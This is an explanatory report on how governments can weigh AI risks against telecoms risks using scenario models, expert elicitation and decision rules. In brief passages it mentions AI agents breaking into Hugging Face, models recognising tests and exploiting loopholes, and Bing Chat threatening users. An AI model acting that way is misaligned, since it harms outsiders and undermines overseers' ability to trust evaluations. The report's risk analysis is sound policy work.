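Scoring a loss-of-control scenario would be hard, because the recorded cases mostly come from tests and are weak evidence about ordinary use. A published guess could also give planners false confidence. But officials already accept a very wide range for digital outages and could publish an equally wide one for an AI event. On balance, the case for including at least one acute AI scenario is strong, even if its first score is poor.

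### The EU's list of critical technologies

In October 2023, the European Commission recommended that member states assess the risks of ten critical technology areas, which cover both AI and telecoms. It considered four areas most likely to present the most sensitive and immediate risks: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. Telecoms falls under one of the other six, which groups advanced connectivity with navigation and other digital technologies.

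The Commission chose the areas by three criteria:

- how far a technology could transform an economy or greatly improve performance in many sectors
- whether it has both civil and military uses, and could undermine peace and security
- whether someone could use it to violate human rights

The list mainly concerned technology security and technology leakage. Leakage means that valuable knowledge reaches a foreign government or company that could use it against European interests. An assessor should therefore place the list in the row for stolen assets, alongside the American complaint about Chinese companies copying models.

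The three criteria do not measure how likely a network is to fail or an agent is to attack someone. A technology can also rank high partly because it is useful. AI's place among the four therefore does not show that a European operator faces more danger from its AI than from its base stations. The connectivity area focuses on future technologies such as 6G, while the EU addresses the security of existing 5G networks through a separate toolbox.

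The Commission narrowed its focus in January 2025, when it asked governments to review European companies' investments abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies, leaving out biotechnologies and connectivity. It was choosing where to look for technology leaks through investment and did not rescore the original ten areas.

### American assessments that lacked a level of risk

The United States tried to assess AI risks in each critical infrastructure sector, including communications, energy and water. An executive order of October 2023 required the federal agencies responsible for these sectors to send the Department of Homeland Security an AI risk assessment for each one within 90 days, and then every year.

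The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the first assessments in December 2024. It looked for six things: a documented method, the uses of AI in the sector, the possible risks, the level of each risk, ways to reduce it, and a clear link between each remedy and the risk it addresses.

The agencies had submitted the assessments, but none fully covered all six. All of them identified uses of AI, such as improving surveillance, but none fully evaluated the level of risk, which requires estimating both the size of the harm and its probability. The agencies therefore had not established which risks most needed a remedy, and could not properly match remedies to risks.

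The agencies cited the 90-day deadline. The GAO also blamed the department's guidance, which left out some of what an assessment needed. The department issued a better template in August 2024, but this still did not fully cover how to identify risks and their likelihood. The GAO recommended that the department quickly fill the gaps, and the department agreed.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, ending its requirement for annual assessments. The department has since worked on narrower problems. In December 2025 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and foreign partners published principles for using AI safely in the systems that control industrial equipment. In July 2026 the department ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Operators can use the principles to make AI systems safer, and agencies can obey the order, without knowing how AI compares with telecoms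 as a risk to their sectors.

Britain's assessment of AI as a chronic risk would also fall short on the GAO's fourth test, because it describes risks and remedies but gives no level of risk. British officials left the level out deliberately because they doubt that probabilities work for chronic risks, whereas the American agencies had set out to assess the risk but had not finished. In both countries, a planner who wants to compare AI with telecoms lacks a level of risk for AI.

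## Estimate the risks with scenario models

A scenario model is one way to estimate the level of risk, which the British and American assessments of AI don't give. The modeller describes one attack in detail, splits it into steps, and estimates the attacker's chance of success at each step and the loss if every step succeeds. Nuclear engineers used this method early on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale attempt to break a catastrophic failure into smaller events and combine their probabilities.

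### How to build a model

Suppose criminals try five times a year to shut down the base stations of the mobile operator with 40,000 customers. These figures are invented.

| Step | Chance of success if the earlier steps worked |
|---|---|
| Get into the operator's network | 20% |
| Gain administrator rights | 50% |
| Reach the software that controls the base stations | 40% |
| Switch them off before anyone intervenes | 50% |

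Each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). With five attempts a year, the chance of at least one shutdown is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. If each shutdown costs £2 million, the expected loss is 5 × 0.02 × £2 million, or £200,000 a year.

Attackers may also be able to try more than one method. If a stolen password has a 20 per cent chance of working, a software flaw has a 10 per cent chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works when attackers try both is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02, or 28 per cent.

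The model helps the operator decide where to spend money. Halving the attackers' chance of success at any one step halves the risk, so the operator can start with the step that is cheapest to make harder.

The 20 per cent chance for the first step is only an estimate, so the modeller gives each step a range instead, such as 5 to 40 per cent. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value at random from each range, multiplies the values together and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a spread of possible losses, and the modeller can report how often the loss exceeds, say, £1 million.

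### A ransomware model with published numbers

The most detailed public models of AI-assisted attacks come from SaferAI, which researches AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine of them for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), covering attacks that range from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. They published the full working for one, in which criminals steal and encrypt the data of a small or medium-sized company and demand a ransom.

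The modellers began with a scenario in which AI gives attackers no real help. For each estimate below, they thought the true value had a 5 per cent chance of being less than the low value and a 5 per cent chance of being more than the high value.

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
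| Loss per successful attack (ransom plus recovery) | $0.35 million | $0.8 million | $1.9 million |

The estimated chance that an attempt succeeds is 6.4 per cent, so the expected loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year worldwide.

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics. This attack needs 11 of them. For example, Murray and colleagues gave attackers a 65 per cent chance of spreading from the first computer to the rest of the network, because small companies rarely divide their networks into separate parts. They gave attackers a 90 per cent chance of then collecting the data.

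The figure of ten groups rests on several guesses. It starts from an estimated 700 groups or individuals that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others, of which an estimated 200 are teams of roughly ten people. It then assumes that 40 per cent of these teams attack smaller companies, that 40 per cent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of the teams that do both get in through a software flaw.

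The number of attempts depends heavily on what counts as one. One published total implies about 160,000 attempts a year per criminal, probably because it includes every phishing email or automated scan. Murray and colleagues counted only attempts to exploit a flaw, and chose 200 based on estimates of 150, 350 and 400.

They also checked the result against what criminals earn. Scaled up to all such criminals, the model implies about $600 million a year in ransoms, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This makes the total more believable, but the model could still overestimate the number of attackers and underestimate the attempts per attacker, because those errors would offset each other.

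Multiplying all the low values gives a loss of about $1.7 million a year, and multiplying all the high ones gives about $2.4 billion, roughly 1,450 times as much. But the factors are unlikely to be all low or all high at once. If they vary independently, the top of a simulation's 90 per cent range would be very roughly 90 times the bottom. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the number of groups, so better intelligence about who carries out these attacks would improve the estimate more than better data on ransom payments.

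### Turning test results into probabilities

To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The modellers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty, then asked experts to estimate each factor in the model, assuming that criminals had an AI system that could solve a given task and every easier one.

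Of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached, nine took part in a Delphi study, a form of repeated, structured questioning. For ten factors at five levels of difficulty, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons at an online workshop and estimated everything again.

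The discussion revealed disagreements that a single number would have hidden. Some experts thought AI would bring in many new attackers. Others replied that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation is not technical, since LockBit, a large gang, had demanded a one-bitcoin deposit from its partners. The experts agreed that AI could save attackers a lot of time, but some doubted that gangs would use it to attack more often, because more attacks might attract the police.

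The nine experts worked on only one model. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. One human specialist then checked its answers for implausible values.

Some links between the benchmarks and real attacks are weak. No benchmark tested persuasion or negotiation, so the modellers used Cybench's cryptography puzzles to estimate changes in ransom payments, though they admitted that the two are probably barely related.

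The modellers also had to describe an AI system's ability by the hardest task it could solve, although AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system with BountyBench results had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. The modellers added these ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the ranks added up to no more than 113. The first 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

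### How far apart the estimates were

Human and simulated experts both estimated the values in the ransomware model, and comparing their estimates shows how much the choice of expert matters. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the humans', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. These gaps multiply through the model, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

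The humans' average was also above the middle half of their results, because a few very large losses pulled it up. An official who quoted only that average would report a loss larger than at least three-quarters of the simulated ones.

The experts varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts further from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as people who know they are in a minority arguably should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value and gave an estimate three times lower.

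Seven of the nine models showed more risk with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and phishing showed the largest increase. That result is weaker than it looks because it relies on simulated experts and on benchmarks that do not test phishing.

In the other two models, which covered espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce risk. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, so part of the apparent fall in risk may come from the method. If a baseline includes a small chance of a very large loss, leaving out that chance lowers the average even if nothing else changes.

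Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models leave out new defences and assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards, and both choices tend to raise the estimates. The AI systems they model are also a year old. The models cover only human attackers, so they can't be used to estimate the chance of another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. None of the nine covers the shutdown of a mobile network. The closest are two models of attacks on electricity companies and one of an attack that floods businesses, possibly including telecoms companies, with traffic.

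The models are still useful because they show which assumptions to debate. An expert who thinks there are 30 such ransomware groups rather than 10 can change that number and see the expected loss triple.

### What later work found

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues, including several of SaferAI's modellers, reported that a workshop with 22 experts had found no agreement on which kind of model suits which AI risk. This is a practical problem in Europe, where the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

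Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an AI tool gives the attacker an 80 per cent chance of success at every step if the tool turns out to be good, or 20 per cent if it turns out to be poor. If both are equally likely, the average chance at each step is 50 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, but the true chance that the whole attack succeeds is the average of 0.8⁵ and 0.2⁵, or about 16 per cent. SaferAI's models reduce this problem by tying the steps to the same benchmarks, but they do not remove it.

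The baseline is also getting harder to measure. Databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped an attacker, and as more criminals use AI, there will be fewer attacks without it to compare against.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes SaferAI's method for biological weapons, where modellers would depend mainly on expert judgement because there are few past cases, whereas cyber experts can draw on decades of incident records. An official could therefore receive estimates for a telecoms attack and an AI-assisted biological attack in the same format, with far less evidence behind the second.

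Simulated experts could make such estimates much cheaper to produce, but someone must first show that they are reliable. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on evaluating panels of language models instead of putting their answers straight into a risk model. It cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

### When the attacker sees the defences

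Many security assessments calculate risk by multiplying threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence. The formula works reasonably well for storms, whose paths don't depend on how well buildings are protected. Cox's *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) explains why it can mislead when an intelligent attacker can choose the least protected target.

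Suppose an operator has two main sites. A successful attack would cost £200 million at site A and £180 million at site B, and an attack on either has a 50 per cent chance of success. Analysts expect one attack, with a 90 per cent chance that it will be on A. The operator can spend its whole budget on A, which would cut an attack's chance of success there to 10 per cent, or split the budget between the sites, which would cut it to 30 per cent at each.

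| Choice | Expected loss by the formula | Expected loss if the attacker sees the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | £99 million | £100 million |
| Protect A only | £27 million | £90 million |
| Protect both | £59.4 million | £60 million |

The formula favours protecting A only, because it keeps the chance of an attack on A at 90 per cent. But an attacker who learns of the new defences will attack B instead and expect to cause £90 million of damage. Protecting both sites is better by £30 million.

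Cox recommends a two-level model instead. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least damage. He also points out that defenders cannot simply add together the risks they calculate with the formula. If either of two cables can carry all of an island's traffic, losing one does little harm but losing both does a great deal, so adding the two cables' separate risks can miss the main danger.

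One weakness of a two-level model is that the defender has to guess what the attacker wants and knows. For example, a spy may care more about staying hidden than about causing damage. The operator can deal with this by testing its plan against several kinds of attacker.

The attacker who targeted the South Korean banks avoided core systems and went for weaker ones, roughly as Cox would expect. AI tools that look for weaknesses automatically probably make such switching easier. SaferAI leaves defenders' reactions out of its models because it thinks attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. That assumption may be reasonable for the next year, but it is a poor one for a ten-year investment in a telecoms network.

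### A worked example: AI and a national telecoms attack

Suppose, for illustration, that without AI, a major attack on a country's telecoms has a 4 per cent chance each year and would cost £3 billion. The expected loss is 0.04 × £3 billion, or £120 million a year.

Now suppose AI lets attackers make 1.5 times as many attempts, and each attempt is 1.2 times as likely to succeed. Defenders use AI too, which multiplies the chance of success by 0.8. The yearly chance becomes 4 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.8, or 5.76 per cent.

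| Case | Chance per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4% | £120 million |
| Only attackers use AI | 7.2% | £216 million |
| Both sides use AI | 5.76% | £172.8 million |

AI's share is the difference between the last case and the first, £52.8 million a year. A treasury must count it only once. If the telecoms department reports a risk of £172.8 million and the AI department separately reports £52.8 million for AI-assisted telecoms attacks, adding them gives £225.6 million, which counts AI's share twice. The treasury can list the £52.8 million under either heading, as long as it subtracts it from the other.

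The result depends heavily on the multipliers. If AI could multiply the number of attempts by anything from 1 to 4, and defensive AI could multiply the chance of success by anything from 0.5 to 1, the yearly chance runs from 2.4 to 19.2 per cent and the expected loss from £72 million to £576 million. At the low end AI saves the country £48 million a year, and at the high end it costs £456 million, so the assessor cannot tell whether AI makes the network more or less safe.

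The assessor can at least work out how much attempts would have to rise for AI to increase the risk. If defensive AI halves attackers' chance of success, attempts must rise by more than about 67 per cent. If it cuts the chance by a fifth, a rise of just over 4 per cent is enough. A government could therefore learn a lot by counting attempts on operators over time, even if it never found out how many attackers used AI.

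Multiplying a yearly chance is an approximation, because a large enough multiplier would give a chance above 100 per cent. If the 4.8-fold increase at the high end means 4.8 times as many independent attacks, the yearly chance is 1 − 0.96^4.8, or about 17.8 per cent instead of 19.2. This error is much smaller than the uncertainty about the multipliers. Over two years, the period the British register uses for attacks, the range from 2.4 to 19.2 per cent a year would span three of its five likelihood bands.

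The calculation also assumes that attackers keep the same target. If better telecoms defences lead them to attack water companies instead, the estimated risk to telecoms will fall by more than the country's total risk.

### Tracing AI through national critical functions

One way to deal with such shifts is to start from the services a country needs and work back to what could stop them. The American government lists these services as national critical functions, which include distributing electricity and providing mobile networks. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposes that CISA assess how frontier AI could affect the ten most vulnerable functions, drawing on databases of methods for attacking AI systems and for using AI to attack others.

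For example, an analyst might find that shops rely on card payments that run over a mobile network, and that an attacker could use AI-written messages to deceive the network operator's staff. AI is then a cause, the telecoms network is where the attack happens, and the shops bear the loss. The analyst counts that loss once and doesn't need to classify it as an AI risk or a telecoms risk.

Ee and colleagues want the assessment repeated at least every one to two years. They warn that more powerful models may have dangerous abilities that their developers could not have predicted from earlier versions. Even two years seems long now that open-weight models follow the best hosted ones within months. Climate change also threatens many of these functions, but a good study of how rising seas will affect coastal telephone exchanges should stay useful for much longer.

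Ee and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of their proposal. Its databases could help attackers, so their owners might need to restrict access. The approach also covers only hostile people, so it would miss an AI agent that damages a payment system with no attacker involved, unless CISA added such cases separately.

### Comparing AI with other catastrophes

The 2024 Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment by RAND, an American research organisation, compared AI with a broader range of hazards, including asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war. It could not quantify the risk from AI in the same way as the other risks. Geologists can use the remains of past eruptions to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, and astronomers can count asteroids. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and new models can change the risk within a year.

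An assessor who cannot estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe can still describe how one might happen and which developments would make it more likely. Leaving the likelihood column blank is better than choosing a number just to fill the table, provided readers do not take the blank for zero. SaferAI's narrower scenarios are easier to quantify because people have been recording ransomware attacks for years.

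### How much risk is too much?

Before a government or company can use a risk estimate to decide whether to act, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked for such limits in the safety policies of 12 AI developers. It defines a risk tolerance as the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. For example, a company might accept a chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year that its model contributes to more than 100 deaths.

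All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining a tolerance. Many of their limits used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues also scored a hypothetical company that matched the best performer on each criterion. It would still have scored only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk, so the developers cannot solve the problem just by copying each other.

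Some companies have used numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives four examples:

- Magic set a limit at a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack
- Meta referred to flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find
- an early version of OpenAI's framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later dropped this
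- xAI defined a catastrophic event as one causing over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage

The first three measure what a model can do, and the fourth measures how bad an event would be. None of them sets a probability of an event above which the company has to stop. California's frontier AI law has a similar gap. According to Jackson and colleagues, its definition of catastrophic risk covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and "plausibly" could mean almost any probability.

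Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which wants developers to build risk models, so their criteria unsurprisingly reward companies that do. They also scored what the policies promised, not what the companies did. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A developer could also fairly object that a precise limit helps little when experts' estimates differ tenfold, but publishing a numerical limit would at least let outsiders notice when a company relaxes it.

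Governments also need to set tolerances. Suppose a minister decides that the country should accept at most a 5 per cent yearly chance of the £3 billion telecoms attack. The central estimate of 5.76 per cent is over the limit, but the range starts at 2.4 per cent, so officials who dislike the conclusion can point to the lower figure. The minister should therefore specify how sure officials must be that the risk is below 5 per cent.

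## Weigh possible future harm against documented harm

A treasury may have to choose between preventing a harm that attackers cause every year and preventing a larger one that may never happen. Scenario models help, but estimates of the larger harm usually still span a wide range, so officials also need a rule for choosing. Five rules are common, and they don't all lead to the same choice.

In an invented example, hardening a country's telecoms networks would save £80 million a year. We can treat that figure as firm because attacks on telecoms have a long record. A measure to contain AI agents costs the same and would prevent an event that causes a loss of £5 billion. Experts put the yearly chance of that event between 0.2 and 5 per cent, so the measure would save between 0.002 × £5 billion and 0.05 × £5 billion, or £10 million to £250 million a year. The two measures are worth the same if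 the chance is £80 million ÷ £5 billion, or 1.6 per cent. The experts' range includes values on both sides of this break-even point, so it doesn't show which measure would save more.

### Expected value

The assessor finds a measure's expected value by multiplying each possible saving by its probability and adding the results. If the two ends of the range are equally likely, the AI measure saves 13 units a year on average, so the treasury prefers it to telecoms hardening. The treasury should switch to telecoms hardening only if it thinks the low end is more than about 71 per cent likely.

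A treasury that uses this rule for many decisions will save the most in the long run, provided its probabilities are right. The rule also exposes hidden assumptions. An official who refuses to guess the chance of an AI disaster but buys telecoms hardening to save more has acted as if that chance were below 1.6 per cent.

Expected loss is a less reliable guide for very large losses, however. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of losing 5 million units gives an expected loss of 50 units a year, more than anything else in the example. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is half a unit. Nobody can tell those chances apart for an event that has never happened, so the ranking depends on a guess. An average also doesn't show how bad a single year could be. A country might rather lose 13 units every year than run a 2.6 per cent yearly risk of losing 500, although the expected loss is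 the same.

### Discounting weak evidence

An assessor can also give less weight to savings with weaker evidence. Telecoms hardening might keep its full 8 units, while the AI measure, which depends on projections, gets half weight and falls from 13 units to 6.5. The treasury then buys telecoms hardening. It would buy the AI measure only if the assessor gave that measure more than about 62 per cent of its full weight.

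There are good reasons to discount estimates of future harm somewhat. Officials who choose the most attractive of many rough estimates tend to choose one that is too high, and the people who make projections may want funding or publicity. But halving a poor estimate moves it towards zero, as if missing evidence meant that the harm was small. It can also count the same doubt twice, because the experts' wide range already reflects their doubt.

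A fairer way to discount the AI estimate is to average it with what similar measures have achieved. Suppose past security measures of this cost saved an average of 6 units a year. If the AI estimate of 13 gets a weight of one-third and the past average gets two-thirds, the adjusted estimate is 13 ÷ 3 + 6 × 2 ÷ 3, or 8.3 units, about the same as for telecoms hardening. Multiplying the AI estimate by one-third would give only 4.3. It is hard to decide which past measures are similar enough to include.

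### Precaution against the worst case

A cautious treasury might ignore probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. If it buys telecoms hardening, the AI risk could still cost it 25 units a year. If it buys the AI measure, it will lose the 8 units that telecoms hardening would have saved. It therefore buys the AI measure, because 8 is less than 25. It has to compare the losses that remain, because comparing the guaranteed savings (8 units for telecoms and 1 for AI) would favor telecoms hardening.

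This rule suits harms that a country could not recover from and whose probability nobody can estimate. Governments reasoned similarly when they excluded Huawei because of what Beijing might order it to do. But the treasury would make the same choice whether one expert in a hundred believed the 5 per cent figure or all of them did, so the rule gives an advantage to whoever describes the most frightening scenario. Precautions have worst cases too. For example, restrictions that keep AI tools from attackers could leave a phone company unable to find flaws in its own systems.

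### Least regret across scenarios

Regret is the difference between what a choice saves and what the best choice would have saved in the same circumstances.

| Choice | Saving if the chance is 0.2% | Saving if the chance is 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms only | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| AI only | 1 | 25 | 7 |
| 71% of the money on AI, 29% on telecoms | 3 | 20 | 5 |

Let x be the share of the money spent on AI, and assume each measure works in proportion to its funding. The regret is 7x if the chance is 0.2 per cent and 17(1 − x) if it is 5 per cent. The best split minimises the larger of these two regrets. It does so when they are equal, at x = 17/24, or about 71 per cent.

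The split keeps the treasury from being badly wrong either way, and the treasury doesn't need to estimate how likely each end is. If the ends are equally likely, the split saves 11.5 units on average, about 1.5 fewer than buying only the AI measure.

The weakness is that the answer depends on the top of the experts' range. If they raise it from 5 to 10 per cent, AI's share of the money rises to 86 per cent, and if they lower it to 2 per cent, the share falls to 22 per cent. Many measures also don't work in proportion to their funding. For example, a system that logs only 71 per cent of an agent's actions may miss the break-in.

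### Waiting while buying information

Suppose a study could show for certain which end of the range was right. If it was the low end, the treasury would buy telecoms hardening and save 8 units. If it was the high end, it would buy the AI measure and save 25. The average saving is 16.5 units, 3.5 more than the treasury expects to save by buying the AI measure without a study. Perfect information is therefore worth 3.5 units for each year the decision lasts.

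Real studies are sometimes wrong. A study that was right 80 per cent of the time would be worth only 1.1 units a year, and one that was right less than about 71 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because the treasury should then buy the AI measure whatever the result.

AI tests may be getting less reliable. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

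Waiting to see whether the disaster happens is an especially slow way to learn how likely it is. Even if its yearly chance is at the high end, 5 per cent, there is a 60 per cent chance that ten years will pass without it. Those ten years would lower the probability that the high-end figure is correct only from 50 to 38 per cent, and the AI measure would still have the higher expected saving. The treasury should switch to telecoms only after about 18 years without the disaster.

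Officials can learn faster from earlier signs, and they should agree beforehand how they will respond to them. Suppose a more sceptical treasury gives the high end a 20 per cent chance. It starts with telecoms hardening, because the AI measure would save only 5.8 units on average. It also thinks that a break-in by an AI agent in ordinary commercial use is three times as likely if the high end is right. The first such break-in would raise the probability of the high end to 43 per cent and the expected saving to 11.3 units, so the treasury should then switch to the AI measure. It can record the break-in as a trigger for switching, with a date for reviewing the decision if none happens. Without a written trigger, people who prefer to wait can always ask for another study.

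### When delay costs more than error

The value of waiting depends on whether officials can reverse their decision later. If the treasury can move its money every year, it can buy the AI measure now and switch when the study is finished. Suppose instead that the AI measure needs a ten-year contract that the treasury can't cancel. If it signs now, it expects to save 130 units over the ten years. If it spends the money on telecoms for a year while a perfect study runs, it saves 8 units that year and expects to save 16.5 in each of the next nine. That totals 156.5 units, 26.5 more than signing now. Signing now would be better if the study took more than about four years.

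Permanent harm is a reason to act sooner. Suppose a government can make a developer wait three months before publishing a model's weights, but the delay would deprive the public of 12 units of benefit. There is a 2 per cent chance that the model would cause 1,000 units of harm once people had downloaded it, and the extra testing would catch 70 per cent of such cases. The delay would therefore prevent an expected 14 units of harm, slightly more than the benefit lost. If the developer only hosts the model and can withdraw it after the first 100 units of harm, the same delay would prevent an expected 1.4 units.

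When the harm would be permanent and a protective measure is temporary, delaying the measure tends to be worse than adopting it by mistake. The reverse tends to be true when people can recover from the harm but officials can't easily reverse the measure. For example, a government should want better evidence before ordering operators to replace a national radio network than before ordering them to log their suppliers' updates. If both the harm and the measure are permanent, neither acting nor waiting is a safe default, and quick research is especially valuable.

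### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to putting any probability on an AI catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. They say forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

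Officials don't know how much good a restriction would do, or even whether it would reduce the danger. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few companies might make it easier to supervise, but a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone. People also disagree about how to value liberty or the lives of future generations.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true size might be zero and more research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, because further observation probably won't settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developer's or user's intentions, as speculative,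 like the asteroid risk.

That is a good reason to do more research, but a poor reason to ignore the risk in the meantime. The astronomers kept measuring because 2 per cent was too high to ignore. Officials who refuse to use probabilities still face the problem, because their spending will favour one risk over the other. A range such as 0.2 to 5 per cent at least shows readers how little anyone knows.

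Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help whichever view of AI is right. They call this resilience, which means improving a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In the example, the treasury might pay operators to fix known flaws and divide their networks into separate parts. Suppose this prevents 6 units of loss from ordinary attacks and half of the AI loss, for a total of 6.5 to 18.5 units. It would then have a higher expected value than either of the other measures for anyone who gives the high end a probability between 12.5 and 46 per cent. People who disagree a good deal about AI could therefore support the same measure.

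They call many such measures "no regret" policies, which is a little too generous. The resilience measure still has a regret of 1.5 units at the low end and 6.5 at the high end, because the treasury could have spent the money on something better.

The journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a normal technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan report that he accepts their view that AI affects jobs slowly, but not their view of its risks. He thinks AI's abilities emerge in ways even its developers don't foresee, and that this can justify stopping companies from releasing dangerous products.

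Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions need a stronger justification because they limit people's freedom before any harm has occurred. The restrictions also burden companies that build useful tools, not the criminals who misuse them. They recall that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it. The government later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. Automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people do have also been freely available for years, and defenders now use them routinely.

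But they concede that attackers gained a large advantage for a while in the early years of the internet, and that AI might upset the balance again. Schools, hospitals and power grids would be at particular risk. They accept that restricting the most advanced models might help, but only for months, until open-weight models catch up. That leaves room for a short restriction that gives defenders time to prepare.

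The 2026 break-ins also weaken part of their original case. They expected companies to stop and redesign a badly behaved system long before giving it important work. OpenAI's agents did misbehave during testing, as predicted, but the company missed early signs in May and the agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Testing can therefore harm outsiders. But the incidents were not catastrophes, and ordinary security measures would have prevented some of them.

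Resilience is a strong policy against harms from which people can recover, such as an outage or a stolen database. It works less well when the first event could do irreversible harm. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan propose intervening before an attack by screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling dangerous materials. These are still precautions, but they restrict laboratories and their suppliers instead of AI companies.

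### How much evidence should a law require?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) counts them among a broad group making similar demands, including California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill, and the investor Martin Casado, who wanted governments to establish AI's marginal risk first. Marginal risk is the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

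There are good reasons for this. Stopping a model from writing fraudulent emails will achieve little if criminals already write convincing ones without it. A law passed on weak evidence may be hard to repeal and can use up money and political support that a better law would need.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also find some harms easier to measure than others, and much of their funding comes from the industry that regulation would affect. A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

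Demands for more evidence about AI have been compared with those that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used to delay regulation. One such comparison puts a doctor's 1965 testimony on smoking beside a similar-sounding 2024 letter from members of Congress about California's AI bill. The comparison shows that an industry can misuse uncertainty, but not that every appeal to uncertainty is wrong. By 1965, studies of large numbers of people had already linked smoking to disease. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so the tobacco case supports making companies disclose what they know more than it supports banning their products.

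Casper and colleagues also criticise five of Bommasani's co-authors for not declaring ties to companies that regulation might affect. These ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to separate two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers can do with an AI system, for example by banning its sale to hospitals. A process rule governs how developers work, such as a requirement to report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

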